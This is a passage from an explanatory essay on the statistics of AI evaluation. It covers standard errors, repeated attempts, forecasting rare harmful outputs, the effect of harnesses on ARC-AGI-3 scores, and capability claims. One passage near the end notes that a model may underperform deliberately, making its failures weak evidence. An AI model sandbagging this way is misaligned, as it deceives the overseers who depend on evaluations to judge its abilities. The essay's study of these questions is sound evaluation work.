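These estimates depend on the starting assumption, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a set of plausible assumptions and report the range of results. For example, suppose an evaluator's prior knowledge counts as much as ten earlier attempts, with an average success rate somewhere between 10% and 50%. After three successes in ten new attempts, the estimate of $p$ lies between 20% and 40%.

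### The choice of tasks and luck on each attempt

Ten attempts at one simulated network say nothing about how a model would do on another network. A benchmark covers more tasks, but its score then has two sources of error. The evaluator might have chosen easier or harder tasks, and the model might have had good or bad luck on each attempt. If there are $N$ tasks drawn at random from a large pool, with $K$ attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

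$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{\text{mean of } p(1-p)}{K} + \text{variance of } p\right]$$

The first term inside the brackets comes from luck on each attempt, so it shrinks as $K$ grows. The second comes from differences in difficulty between tasks, so repeating the same tasks doesn't reduce it. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the average for the whole pool.

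Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this decomposition into the evaluation of language models, with an example in which $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The mean of $p(1-p)$ is then 1/6, and the variance of $p$ is 1/12. For 100 tasks, this gives the following standard errors:

| Attempts per task | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 200 | 4.1 points |
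| 4 | 400 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 points |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.9 points |

After the first few attempts at each task, further attempts reduce the standard error very little, and adding new tasks reduces it more. A thousand attempts spread over a thousand tasks would give a standard error of 1.6 points, half that of a thousand attempts on 100 tasks.

The imaginary models A and B each have only one of the two sources of error. Model A has a 50% chance of solving each task, so its score varies only through luck on individual attempts, and making ten attempts per task reduces its standard error from 5.0 points to 1.6. Model B always solves the same half of all tasks, so more attempts per task leave its standard error at 5.0 points. Its score depends only on how many of the tasks the evaluator happens to choose are in that half.

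Greedy decoding can therefore make a score look more certain than it is. Miller considers true-or-false questions with the same even spread of $p$. At a temperature of zero, each $p$ becomes 0 or 1, which removes the luck but triples the variance of $p$ from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error for 100 questions is then 5.0 points, however often the evaluator repeats them. Miller recommends keeping the temperature unchanged and averaging several attempts. When the answer is a single token, evaluators can remove the luck by reading the token's probability from the model.

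The second source of error matters only when the score is meant to apply beyond the questions in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which concerns all similar questions. Only luck causes error in benchmark accuracy, so with ten attempts at each of Miller's 100 tasks, its standard error would be 1.3 points, compared with 3.2 for generalized accuracy. A clear difference between two models on a particular test may therefore not be good evidence that they would differ on similar questions.

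NIST's summary, *New Report*, includes a real case in which the same average hid different kinds of variation. A group of models scored about 83% on both word problems about tables and questions about whether an argument is valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on each question but varied more from question to question, so they were closer to model B. On the argument questions, they were closer to model A.

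AISI's time horizons show how having too few tasks can limit what repeated attempts reveal about a model. To calculate its error bands, AISI resampled both the tasks and the attempts 1,000 times. But only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Even if those six were a random sample of such tasks, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar tasks the model can't do would be 39%, and more attempts at the same six wouldn't lower that bound.

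### Comparing two models

Repetition is more valuable when two models attempt the same tasks, because a hard set of tasks lowers both scores and much of that effect cancels in the difference. The choice of tasks then matters only because some tasks suit one model better than the other. If one model's $p$ were exactly 3 points higher on every task, the choice of tasks wouldn't affect the comparison, and luck would be the only source of error.

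Miller's formula for planning such comparisons shows the benefit. Suppose both models have success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. On a test with 198 questions and one attempt per question, an evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 12.9 points. With ten attempts per question, a difference of 6.8 points is enough. (Miller gives 13.2 and 7.5 points, but he takes the variance of the difference between the two models' values of $p$ as 1/9, while his assumptions imply 1/12.)

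In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured how much averaging several attempts per question helps in practice, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. When two models were compared question by question, luck on individual attempts usually contributed more error than the choice of questions. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, if an evaluator compares only the overall scores of two typical models from one attempt per problem, the gap has to be about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to about 8 points, and also averaging several attempts per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

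Repetition also stabilises rankings. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) ranked 11 models on four mathematics competitions, using up to 80 attempts per problem, and measured how many attempts the ranking needed to reach its 80-attempt order and stay there. With the paper's Bayesian estimates, this took about 27 attempts on average for one competition and 44 for another. With pass@k it took about 49 and 70, and on the other two competitions the pass@k ranking often failed to settle within 80 attempts.

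This comparison is somewhat unfair to pass@k. Hariri and colleagues treated the ranking by average accuracy after 80 attempts as correct, and they prove that their Bayesian method, without prior information, always ranks models in the same order as average accuracy. Pass@k measures something else and may rank the same models differently even with unlimited data. More generally, a ranking based on one attempt, or even ten, at a short test may change with more attempts. Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner when the models' intervals overlap. The difference between AISI's April and May counts is inconclusive by that rule, as it is by Fisher's test.

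### When attempts are not independent

All these calculations assume that one result doesn't affect or predict another once $p$ is known. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider this reasonable when each task starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones. The assumption fails when an agent carries memory or the effects of its tool use from one task to the next. For example, an agent that damages its test environment may be unable to succeed again.

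Attempts can also share a cause without influencing each other. If a faulty installation makes ten attempts fail, they amount to one piece of evidence about the installation and none about the model. When $K$ attempts have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they are worth only

$$K_{\text{effective}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

independent attempts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten attempts are worth 1.8.

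Tasks can be related too. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used a set of school mathematics problems, many of which are versions of the same template with different names and numbers. The standard deviation of a small model's score across selections of 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates with 10 problems each. The correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74, so by the formula above, the 100 problems from 10 templates were equivalent to about 13 independent ones. Ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the true score only about half the time.

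The effect is much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 programming tasks come from 12 software projects. Qiu found that the standard deviation for 40 tasks was 7.1 points when the tasks were selected at random and 9.0 when they all came from two projects.

Deciding when to stop by looking at the results can also distort the measured success rate. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, and the evaluator keeps trying until it succeeds, then reports the success rate so far. The reported rate would average about 26%, because the model sometimes succeeds on the first attempt and the evaluator reports 100%. The formulas for intervals require a number of attempts fixed in advance or a correction for the stopping rule.

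### Forecasting rare outputs

The rule of three gives little reassurance about behaviour that is harmful even when it is very rare. A developer who sees no harmful output in 1,000 test queries can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%, but at 0.3%, a million queries would still produce 3,000 harmful outputs. Deployed models process billions of queries a day, so developers can't run a test as large as the deployment.

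Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict rare outputs from much smaller tests. For each test query, they estimated the probability that it would produce the behaviour, even if that probability was tiny, rather than only recording whether it did so once. They then looked at how quickly the highest probability rose as the number of queries grew, and extended the trend to larger numbers of queries.

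If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds, their method assumes that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) = C n^{-c}$$

where $C$ and $c$ are positive constants estimated from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other rare extremes, gives reasons to expect this pattern. In the made-up example below, each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\ln Q(n)$ by 0.8. A test with 1,000 queries provides the first two rows, and the method predicts the others.

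| Riskiest query out of | $-\ln Q(n)$ | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.4 | 0.17% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 5.1 | 0.60% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000.

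Some of the remaining forecasts were far off, since the average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest ones. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

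Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which takes much less computation than sampling many answers and checking each one. The researchers also ran a smaller test in which they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases in this test, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would produce the behaviour more than half the time.

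Jones and colleagues also found that the combined risk from many queries can be high even when no single query is dangerous. Their forecasts of this risk, based on 1,000 queries, had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies a similar method to queries a model hasn't yet received. If a share $F(\tau)$ of queries have a risk no higher than $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. So if one query in a thousand exceeds the threshold, the chance of at least one in the first thousand is 63%. The study used 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, and estimates from 30% of this data predicted the risk in the other 70% well. But if paraphrases of the same query fell into both groups, the test was easier than predicting the risk of entirely new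 queries.

Jones and colleagues assume that future queries will come from the same distribution as the test queries. But people who want harmful information change their approach when the first one fails, and other users find new uses for a model after its release. The method is also untested at the scale of a real deployment, because the deployments that Jones and colleagues simulated were at most a thousand times larger than their tests.

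## Which failures will more attempts not explain?

More attempts under the same settings give a better estimate of the model's probability of success under those settings. A failure is random if the model often succeeds under the same settings, and systematic if it nearly always fails. Repetition averages out random failures, but a systematic failure persists until someone changes the conditions or the model. For example, a model can keep failing on one wording of a question even if it would succeed on its first attempt at another.

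Suppose half of all reasonable wordings of a question lead a model to the right answer 80% of the time, and the other half never do. An evaluator who picks one wording and tries it ten times has about a 50% chance of seeing only failures. An evaluator who tries ten wordings once each has a 0.6% chance ($0.6^{10}$). A real example is the question about the height of Mount Bartle Frere, which a model using greedy decoding always gets wrong when the prompt mentions a bank balance.

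### A diagnostic sequence

In model evaluation, elicitation means trying to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, sampling or further training. When a model fails, evaluators can change one thing at a time, roughly in order of how much help each change gives the model.

| Step | What a success suggests | How the help could supply the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the attempt | The earlier failure was partly chance | It can't, though a lucky guess may pass |
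| Reword the task | The wording was the obstacle | The new wording contains a hint or the method |
| Change the answer format | The model had information that its answers didn't show | The options narrow the choice or make guessing easy |
| Change the scaffold | The model lacked memory, tools or room to work | The software contains a strategy for the task |
| Give examples | The model hadn't identified the task | The examples teach the rule |
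| Train further | The ability was there or nearly there, if very little training was enough | The training data teach the skill |

A success near the top of the table is stronger evidence of the original model's ability than one near the bottom. At any step, an evaluator can check where the ability came from by giving the same help to a much weaker model. If the weaker model also succeeds, the help probably accounts for most of the success. The evaluator can also try the help on tasks its designers have never seen.

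ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions. As an extreme case, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human players' moves. Any model attached to this program would get a perfect score on those games without contributing anything.

In the same paper, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a version of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one, which was software that researchers had built for games of this kind. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The 97.1% shows that the model could read the grid and carry out a suitable strategy, so it hadn't failed the first game for lack of either ability. It doesn't show that the model could have found the strategy by itself, and the second game suggests that the harness helped only where its strategy fit the game.

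### Task demands

Developmental psychologists have long had to decide what a failed test shows. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, although they can't yet say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Psychologists call such extra requirements task demands, as distinct from the difficulty of the task itself. For example, larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, while presenting the sums as word problems adds a reading demand.

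Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether these demands hold back weaker models more than stronger ones. They used 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, all trained only on next-token prediction. Each test came in two versions with different demands.

One comparison was between having the model write the answer and only checking whether it gave the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives. The tasks were number patterns and trick questions. For example, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. Many people say the coat costs $3, but it costs $1.50. The other comparison was between asking the model a question about language, such as which of two sentences was more grammatical, and directly reading the probabilities it gave the sentences. The researchers tested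 predictions of a passage's last word in a similar way.

Models generally did better on the lower-demand versions, and the gap tended to be smaller for larger models. This link with size was statistically significant for number patterns, grammar and word prediction, but not for the trick questions. For the Pythia models, though, the gap hardly changed with size on several of the tasks. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B at ten points in its training. On number patterns and word prediction, it did well on the low-demand tests earlier in training than on the high-demand ones.

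Guessing may explain part of the gap. Someone who picks blindly between two answers is right half the time, but someone who has to write the answer is almost never right by luck. A model that can't solve the problems at all would therefore show a large gap, which would shrink as the model learned. On the trick questions, the small models gave the right answer slightly more probability than the tempting one, but they gave much more to odd answers that were neither. This is weak evidence that they could solve these problems.

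The grammar test avoids this problem because blind guessing gives 50% in both versions. Some small models scored little above 50% when asked which sentence was more grammatical, but did better when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. This is good evidence that the question itself was an obstacle. These models are now old, and the trend suggests that a stronger model should be less affected by an awkward test, but other demands could still have large effects.

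### Right answers that never come out

A model sometimes fails to answer a question correctly in a thousand attempts even though it contains information about the right answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They asked roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, product manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers at a temperature of 1 and had a language model grade them. If the correct answer from their dataset hadn't come up, they added it to the list by hand.

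They then measured how well different scores separated right answers from wrong ones:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer has the higher score}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

The first score was the probability that the model would write the answer. The second was the probability that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The third came from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity as the model processes a question and an answer. The researchers trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions, so it couldn't have learned the tested facts during training.

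One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus from Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1.2%, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. When asked to judge the answers, it gave "Volvo Buses" and the wrong answer "BMW Group" the same score. The probe ranked both correct names above all four wrong ones. *K* was 3/8 for the probability of writing the answer, 5/8 for the model's own judgement and 8/8 for the probe.

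Over all questions, the probe's *K* averaged 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best score based on the model's outputs. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. By the rule of three, the model would probably give such an answer less than 0.3% of the time, so more sampling would find it slowly.

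Luck can't easily explain the 9%, since a random ranking of a list with 50 wrong answers puts the right one first only 2% of the time. The probe's training is a more serious worry. Its right examples were the models' greedy answers and its wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, so it may have partly learned to recognise tidy names, and the answers added by hand were tidy too. Grading errors also matter, because a single wrong label can change a question's result in the strict count.

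If the result holds, these models can contain enough information to recognise an answer that they almost never write. Whether such a model "knows" who makes the bus depends on whether knowing requires being able to say it. The information is of limited use to someone who needs the answer. Picking the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the samples.

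### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out the rules and the goal by making moves. The score for a level depends on the number of actions:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{actions in the human baseline}}{\text{actions the model took}}\right)^2$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for that level (a cap limits the credit for beating the baseline). An overall score of 60% therefore doesn't mean the model wins 60% of games. Luck plays little part because, apart from some easy opening levels, the designers aimed for levels that random moves would solve at most once in 10,000 tries.

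When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark appeared in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the poor results of the company's models partly to the test software. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the game record once that record grew too long. The model still had recent moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them.

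OpenAI turned on two settings it also uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from earlier moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. No number of repeated attempts under the old settings would have shown that the model could do this, because every attempt had the same gaps in memory.

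In September 2026, ARC Prize tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, on unpublished games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

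| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of effort, but the gap is large at every level. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

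OpenAI's announcement page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented 99.9% as the model's own score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that an assembled system achieved that result, while OpenAI sells a model. It points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. It also criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness.

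François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, had already suggested which setups to allow in response to OpenAI's July results. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejects harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that are available to all customers and weren't developed for the test. He acknowledged that comparisons between companies become less equal when each uses its own settings, but found this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

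According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, critics call the adapter a proprietary harness that rival developers can't use, while TNW says that it relies on documented features that any developer can call. Both can be true, since a customer may use the features with OpenAI's models while a rival company can't use them with its own.

By Chollet's rule, the higher score is legitimate evidence about the model. The adapter's memory features contain no strategy for the games, so the strategies must have come from Astra. With similar settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3%, even on the easier public games. Human players also remember their thinking from one move to the next, so the adapter's memory makes the test conditions closer to those for the human baseline.

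The 62.7% measures how well a model performs when it has to choose what to write down, which ARC Prize also cares about. ARC Prize believes that a future AI with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions, and it now reports both scores. The published scores don't show how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning and how much from compaction. A developer whose software discards the reasoning can't count on 99.9%, no matter who is right about the word "model".

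### Examples and further training

Examples in a prompt can show a model what kind of answer someone wants, or they can teach it the rule for the task. If a model can decode a fourth message after seeing three worked examples of an invented code, it can infer the code from examples, but the code may have been new to it. An evaluator could instead give examples from a different task with the same answer format. If these help just as much, the model probably failed at first because of the format.

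*TeachBench* (2026) has one language model teach another and measures how much the student improves. The best teacher raised the student's pass@1 by 7.63 points, compared with 4.37 points when the student received the relevant knowledge without a lesson. *TeachBench* concludes that teaching mainly unlocks existing potential, but the test could hardly have shown that teaching adds new abilities, because the student's pass@64 was already near its maximum.

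Further training is the most powerful kind of help and the hardest to interpret. Harding and Sharadin suggest that success after a little training is indirect evidence of an existing ability, which leaves open how much training counts as a little. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure in bits. They point out that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can perform identically before training, so evaluators have to look at how training proceeds.

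Let $\ell_i$ be the model's loss on training example $i$ just before it learns from that example, and $L$ the fully trained model's average loss on new examples. The excess description length is

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L)$$

EDL estimates how much useful information a model has absorbed from the training data. Suppose two models start out guessing on yes-or-no questions, with a loss of 1 bit per question, and training reduces both losses to 0.1 bits. If the first model's loss falls steadily over 10 examples, its EDL is about 5 bits. If the second model's loss falls steadily over 10,000 examples, its EDL is about 4,500 bits. Five bits are far too few to teach most skills from scratch, so the first model probably already had most of what it needed.

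A low figure can still mislead. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can settle much about which rule applies. They also show that models often learn the answer format early, which looks like rapid progress but is separate from learning the skill. Their paper relies on proofs and simplified examples, and it does not give a number of bits at which training stops revealing an ability and starts teaching one.

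*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) measures how far a model is from an ability without changing the model's parameters. It trains a soft prompt, a series of artificial tokens that need not match any words, and checks how long the prompt must be before performance stops improving. Repeating a single token required only a very short prompt, while chess performance kept improving with hundreds of tokens. Unfamiliar notation may account for some of the length chess needed, so this method, too, can make a formatting problem look like a missing skill.

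The change from hidden to usable knowledge may be gradual. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), models learned a medical term's code number more accurately if they had shown traces of knowing it before training. The paper tentatively suggests that training shifts probability towards an existing association.

### Can anyone show that an ability is absent?

According to Gwern's maxim, sampling can't prove that a model lacks knowledge, but there can be other reasons to conclude that it lacks an ability. For example, we don't have to try every prompt to know that a model without tools can't state a random 20-digit number generated after its training ended, except by a lucky guess, which has a chance of 1 in $10^{20}$.

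In most cases evaluators have no such argument, but they can still collect evidence. If a model had an ability, serious and varied efforts to bring it out would probably succeed at some point. Each failure therefore makes the ability less likely. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. If a model without the ability always fails, then

$$P(\text{able} \mid \text{failures}) = \frac{P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{failures} \mid \text{able})}{P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{failures} \mid \text{able}) + P(\text{unable})}$$

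Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that some reasonable conditions would let the model do the task. Six teams then try different methods, and each method has a 40% chance of bringing out the ability if it exists, independently of the others. All six would fail with an able model only $0.6^6$, or 4.7%, of the time. After six failures, the probability that the model has the ability is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.047}{0.5 \times 0.047 + 0.5} \approx 4.5\%$$

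The result depends on the quality and variety of the efforts much more than on the number of attempts.

| Efforts, all of which fail | Chance of this if the model is able | Probability that it is able afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Six different methods, 40% chance each | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Six half-hearted methods, 5% chance each | 73.5% | 42% |
| One method with a 40% chance of suiting the model, repeated 1,000 times | about 60% | about 38% |

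The last row assumes that the method either suits the model, so that some attempt succeeds, or never works. A thousand attempts with the same method therefore count as one effort. The early ARC-AGI-3 results are an example, because every attempt by OpenAI's models ran on software that discarded their reasoning.

The starting probability matters too. An evaluator who was 90% sure of the ability, perhaps because similar models have it, would still put it at 30% after the six serious failures. The 40% also needs support, which evaluators could get by trying the same methods on abilities they know a model has. A model may also underperform deliberately. Its failures are then not random draws, and even six well-designed efforts may provide little evidence of what it can do.

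## What should a capability claim state?

A 5% success rate can be enough for some uses and 99% too low for others, depending on how serious a failure is and whether anyone notices it. A claim about a model's capability should therefore rest on a measure that suits the intended use, and include enough detail for readers to judge the model for other uses.

### Cheap retries

Suppose a programmer wants to repair a fault, and a good set of tests can show within seconds whether a repair works. A model with a success probability of 5% may be all she needs. Sixty independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one working repair ($1 - 0.95^{60}$), and the failures do no harm. Her main concern is the cost. If an attempt costs $a$ and checking it costs $v$, the expected cost of a success is

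$$\frac{a + v}{p}$$

because it takes $1/p$ attempts on average. At 50 cents per attempt, with tests that cost almost nothing, a repair costs about $10. If there are no tests and she has to spend half an hour reading each attempt, at $40 an hour, the cost rises to $410, nearly all of it for checking. If she could do the repair herself for $200, the model would be worth using in the second case only if its success probability were above about 10%.

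The formula assumes that *p* is above zero. If the model can't do the task at all, she would keep paying forever, so she needs a stopping point. After sixty failures in a row, she can be 95% confident that *p* is below 5%.

### Work that nobody checks

An agent that pays a company's invoices is in the opposite position. If it succeeds 99% of the time, a thousand payments will include about ten failures, and the chance of no failures is 0.004%. Suppose the agent saves $5 of staff time per payment, and each failure sends $2,000 to the wrong account and the money can't be recovered. At a failure rate of 1%, the expected loss is $20 per payment, four times the saving. The agent saves money only if it fails less than 0.25% of the time. By the rule of three, showing that with 95% confidence would take about 1,200 test payments without a failure.

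For this kind of work, the buyer needs the failure rate, or pass^k over a realistic number of runs, not pass@k. She also needs to know how bad the failures are. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on the work of Rabanser and colleagues, therefore recommends reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity along with the average.

Many uses lie between these two, because a person reviews the output. According to the Princeton comment, an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for assisting a person but not for working alone. How suitable it is depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. If the agent makes 100 errors in 1,000 runs and the reviewer catches 90, ten get through, the same number as from an unsupervised agent with 99% accuracy.

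### Dangerous capabilities

Like the programmer, someone who wants to misuse a model can often try many times. A 95% failure rate matters little to a hacker who can make sixty attempts. Many people can also try at once. If a thousand users each make one attempt at something the model does 1% of the time, about ten will succeed. So a low success rate in a safety test isn't reassuring by itself. The evaluator should estimate the chance of at least one success in as many attempts as an attacker could make.

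Critics of this approach can object that attackers often can't retry freely. One obstacle is detection. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failed attempt gets the attacker caught with probability $d$. The attacker continues until one or the other happens, so the chance of succeeding first is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)d}$$

With a $p$ of 5%, the chance of succeeding before being detected is 34% if one failure in ten leads to detection, and 10% if half do. Attempts can also be slow or expensive. If each one takes three weeks in a laboratory, sixty take about three and a half years. An attacker also needs feedback. Someone who has sixty sets of instructions and can't tell which one works has to pick one, and it has a 5% chance of working.

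These obstacles matter more for some dangers than for others. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked, while someone working with chemicals or microbes may have to run an experiment to find out. The developer can detect an attacker only if the model runs on the developer's servers. If the developer has published the model's parameters, the attacker can run it privately, although the target may still notice an attack.

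The objection is therefore a reason to choose *k* carefully and justify the choice, but not to test only once. A budget can help to set *k*. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, includes rules against model theft that define a type of outside attacker comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. At $300 per attempt, that much money would pay for more than 3,000 attempts. If nothing else stopped the attacker, that would be enough for a 95% chance of at least one success at a *p* of 0.1%.

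### Sixty-eight open problems

Research mathematics is close to ideal for retries, because a failed proof harms nobody and the program Lean can check a proof written in its formal language. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had solved ten open problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that Lean checks remove the need to trust the model, but mathematicians still have to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem. None of the ten results had been peer reviewed.

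The announcement gave no success rate. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success. OpenAI didn't disclose how many problems had gone unsolved, how much guidance people had given the model, or what the failures had cost. Ten valid proofs show that Astra can sometimes solve open problems, but without the number of failures, nobody can calculate how likely it is to solve the next one.

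Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tried to measure this in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and Thomas Bloom is a mathematician who keeps a catalogue of Paul Erdős's problems. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems that were still open, looking for ones that were interesting and difficult. A model solved a conjecture if it proved or disproved it in Lean. Each of five models made one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

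GPT-6 Astra, in a pre-release version, solved 2 of the 68. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

The result depends on the budget. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software calculated its costs using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. The failed attempts therefore actually cost about $550 each. Astra also solved a third problem in this run, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out because the solution cost $405. They acknowledge that the correction is imperfect, because Astra paced its work using a display that overstated its remaining budget.

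They then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets and different set-ups. The table includes both these and the original run.

| Problem | Solved | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 attempts | none |

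Altogether, Astra solved five problems at least once, and the attempts cost more than $220,000 in computing. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that Astra's score is still 3%. The count of five and the 3% score are both correct, but they support different claims.

The 3% is an estimate of how often Astra solves such a problem with one attempt and $300. The exact 95% interval for 2 successes out of 68 is 0.4% to 10.2%. Epoch's error bars are much narrower than the 95% interval because they show one standard error, about 2 points either way.

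By itself, the score is weak evidence that Astra is better than the other models. If Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally good and had two successes between them, both would go to the same model about half the time. The repeated attempts are stronger evidence, because Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, each time for less than $300. If Sol had an 80% chance of solving each of these problems, it would have failed both only 4% of the time. Astra is therefore probably better at these two problems, but they are weak evidence for a general ranking.

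The five solved problems show what Astra can do with more spending and repeated attempts. Five out of 68 (7%) is neither a success rate nor pass@k, because the number of attempts, the budgets and the set-ups varied. The two figures also don't show how much the problems differ. Astra seems dependable on problem 74, although six successes in six attempts are still compatible with a success probability as low as 61%. On problems 548 and 571, it succeeded once in three attempts each, and both solutions cost more than the benchmark's limit.

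Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, which is $300 divided by 3%. That is the price of solving some problem on a list like this one, not a particular problem. Astra's solutions to problem 74 cost about $160 on average, while for most of the others nobody knows whether any amount would be enough. The price also rises once the easiest problems are solved. Over all the attempts, the cost was about $44,000 for each problem solved.

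The 172 failures don't show that Astra can't solve the other 56 problems. That is about three attempts per problem, and a model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would fail three times in a row about half the time. Some failures may also have come from the success rule. Epoch cites an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. A model could find a correct argument but run out of money before formalising it.

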